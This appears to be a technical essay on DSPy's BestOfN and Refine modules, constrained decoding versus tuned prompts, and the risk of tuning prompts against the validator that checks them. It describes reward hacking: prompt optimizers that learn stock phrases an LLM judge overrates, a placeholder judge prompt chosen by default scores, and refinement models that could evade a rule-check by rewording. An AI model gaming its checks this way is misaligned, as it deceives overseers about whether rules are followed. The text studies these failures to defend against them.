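DSPy no longer supports assertions. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, the modules BestOfN and Refine replaced them in version 2.6. Both take a threshold and a reward function that gives each output a numeric score.

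DSPy's BestOfN runs the program up to N times at a temperature of 1 and returns the first output whose reward reaches the threshold. If none does, it returns the output with the highest reward, so it fails open. The published source code raises no error when this happens.

Suppose a customer paid $40, and the reward is 1 for a refund of up to $40 and 0 for anything larger. The agent makes three attempts, offering $400, $90 and $45, and all three score 0. BestOfN replaces its current best only when a later attempt scores higher, so it returns the first attempt and the retailer pays $400. If the reward instead fell as the refund rose further above $40, BestOfN would select the $45 refund, which still breaks the rule.

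Refine works in the same way but adds feedback. After each failed attempt except the last, a model receives the inputs and outputs, the program's code, the score and the reward function's source code. It writes advice for each step, which the next attempt receives as a hint. DSPy's code for Refine also returns the best attempt when none reaches the threshold. With a reward of 0 or 1, that would again be the first attempt, which had no hints.

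Seeing the reward function should help the model write precise advice, but it can also show the model how to satisfy the code without following the rule. If a check for Rule C searches for street numbers, the model might advise writing them as words.

A developer who replaces Assert with Refine, as the guide recommends, therefore turns a fail-closed check into a fail-open one. To prevent this, the application can run the check again on the module's output and stop if it fails. The application should also handle an empty result. Both modules raise an error after enough crashes, for example if the order database is down, but a newly created module with N set to 2 returns nothing and raises no error when both attempts crash.

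The new modules still allow one rule to serve both purposes, though the developer has to supply it in both places. DSPy's *Built-in module variants* explains that the same kind of function can act as a reward, which selects an output at run time, or as a metric, which selects a program during prompt search.

The placement of a check matters more with Flex, a newer experimental module in DSPy. According to DSPy, the GEPA optimizer can rewrite all of the module's code to improve a metric. A rewrite could remove the refund limit if it were inside that code, so the check belongs outside the module.

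*Harness as an Asset* (2026) applies shared rules to safety-critical engineering and names DSPy Assertions as its closest precedent. It keeps the rules in a versioned registry with access controls, and a board approves changes. The same rule guides both the model that generates a design and the model that reviews it, and the rule can call outside tools such as simulators and formal verifiers.

### Masks against tuned prompts and retries

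In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared masks, which DSPy's experiment did not include, with a prompt optimizer on school mathematics. Each reply had to be a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field, and it counted only if the JSON was valid and the answer correct. The optimizer, AloLab, comes from their own company. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to analyze a smaller model's failures and rewrite that model's system prompt.

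| Model | Hand-written prompt | Mask, no prompt | Hand-written prompt and mask | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 85.8% |

The tuned prompts won easily, but the comparison put the masked versions at a disadvantage. Galeone and colleagues left the format to the mask, so neither masked version had the explicit format instructions that vLLM's documentation recommends. The comparison also lacks an obvious fifth condition, a tuned prompt with a mask.

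An output validator might have done as well as the optimizer in some cases. Gemma scored 0% with the hand-written prompt because it wrapped every reply in Markdown code fences, which the JSON parser rejected. When the software recovered the answers, 88.4% were correct, slightly more than with the tuned prompt. GPT-4o also tended to add code fences, and it scored 95.7% with recovered answers and 95.2% with a tuned prompt. A few lines of code to strip the fences would probably have closed most of the gap between the hand-written and tuned prompts, without any prompt search.

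Tuned prompts also varied between runs. On harder mathematics problems, two of the five prompts that AloLab wrote for Qwen led it to put an extra backslash in its answers. The parser could not read these answers, so scores in those runs were close to zero. When the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku rewrote the prompts for Llama on the school problems, the average fell from 84% to 61%, with a standard deviation of 22 points between runs.

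Masks do better when the only fault is in the output's form. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), four of five small models matched the schema only 79% to 93% of the time. With Outlines or XGrammar, all five reached 100%. The masks fixed missing fields and numbers written as text, but the study classes a missing tool call as a failure of meaning, which masking does not repair. The percentages suggest that the test had only 14 tasks.

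*TreeCoder* (2025) compared rules in the prompt with the same rules applied during generation, and found that models ignored many of the rules in the prompt. Two 7-billion-parameter models almost never followed an instruction to write code without explanations. A constraint that required the output to start with "def" and banned capital letters after the first line raised their success rates to over 30% and over 40%. The ban on capitals is a crude way to exclude English sentences, and it also excludes correct programs that use Python's True, False or None.

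Retrying can be a practical alternative to a mask. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), a study of forecasting, used retries to get free reasoning followed by a fixed format, because constrained decoding was very slow, sometimes taking several hours for one case. Every model produced the required format before reaching the limit of 15 retries. Galeone and colleagues also report that masks made replies 3.6 to 8.2 times slower. Both slowdowns are far greater than the microseconds per token that engine developers measure, so they probably reflect particular tools and settings more than masking itself.

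### Tuning a prompt against its own validator

A tuned prompt is easy to combine with an exact check. If a program can decide whether a reply is valid JSON or a refund is within the limit, the search can use that program to score prompts, and the application can use it again at run time. The run-time check will catch every violation that the search fails to prevent.

A learned validator makes this riskier because it can miss violations. If the refund agent breaks Rule C in 10% of cases and the validator misses 5% of those violations, then 10,000 cases contain 1,000 violations, and the application releases 50 of them, or 0.5% of all cases.

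The retailer now tunes the prompt, using the same validator to count violations. The search cuts detected violations from 950 to 50, which lowers the violation rate on the retailer's dashboard from 9.5% to 0.5%. The number of undetected violations, which was 50 before tuning, may not have fallen, because a prompt that produced fewer of them would not have scored any better.

| Result for 10,000 cases | Caught | Released | Miss rate |
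|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Tuning reduces both kinds equally | 50 | about 3 | 5% |
| Tuning reduces only detectable violations | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Tuning also turns 90 into undetectable ones | 50 | 140 | 74% |

The dashboard shows the same improvement in the last three rows. In the third, customers are no safer than before, since the application still releases 50 violations. The tuning does help the agent write 900 more acceptable replies, with fewer retries or handovers. But the validator, which used to miss 5% of violations, now misses half of those that remain.

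The result fits a different row depending on what the search changes. An instruction to use only details from the current customer's record should reduce both kinds of violation. If the search instead adds an instruction never to write a street address, it would remove the violations that the validator detects most easily, but the agent might start to describe the location indirectly, for example as "the house on the corner".

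Prompt search can find the second kind of change without anyone intending it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes optimizing prompts for an agent that reviewed contracts. A language model judged whether the agent's reasons for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer added an instruction to wrap every explanation in stock phrases that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

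Ordinary software around the judge can create the same opening. In an early prototype, Wahi's optimizer replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for each one. Constant 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the software chose the placeholder prompt.

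### Two evaluators

To fix this, the retailer needs both new test messages and a separate evaluator, because they address different faults. As Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, new cases show whether a prompt has memorised the old ones, but if the same judge scores them, any trick that works on the judge in general will work on them too. The stock phrases would have raised the score on new contracts as well.

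In the worked example, the tuned agent produces 100 violations in 10,000 cases, and the judge used in the search misses 50 of them. If the retailer uses a different judge for the final check, one that misses a random 5% of all violations, the application releases five. But judges often make the same mistakes. If the second judge misses half of the violations that the first one misses, and 5% of the rest, about 28 get through. That is fewer than the 50 the first judge misses, but many more than the second judge's average miss rate would suggest.

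The retailer can tell which case applies only by using labels from outside the loop. If 0.5% of the released messages break the rule, people who read a random 600 of them should find about three breaches. The retailer should keep those labels out of the search.

A better judge would reduce the problem at its source, but Wahi found it hard to improve one by rewriting its instructions. Four rounds of changes to a judge of code quality did not increase its exact agreement with reference ratings. A fifth change, which made the judge write its reasons before its score, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The evidence is limited because a model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 code directories. Tuning the judge also inflated its measured agreement, which reached 80% on the 15 directories used for tuning.

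Wahi now runs mechanical checks before any model reviews a proposed prompt. They limit the number of edits and new examples, and confirm that the output format still works. The software rejects a proposal that fails these checks, even if the reviewing model would approve it. It then tests each approved change and reverses it if the pass rate on the training cases falls. In about 50 rounds, the checks and tests rejected or reversed 13 changes. That count includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

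Using the same judge for the search and in BestOfN makes matters worse, because both steps favour the same mistakes. Suppose one reply in 100 contains a phrase that the judge overrates so much that the reply beats any ordinary one. Choosing the best of five replies would return one with that phrase 4.9% of the time. If a search against the same judge has already raised the phrase's frequency to ten in 100, the figure becomes 41%. Wahi therefore recommends testing the whole combination, even when each part has passed a test separately.
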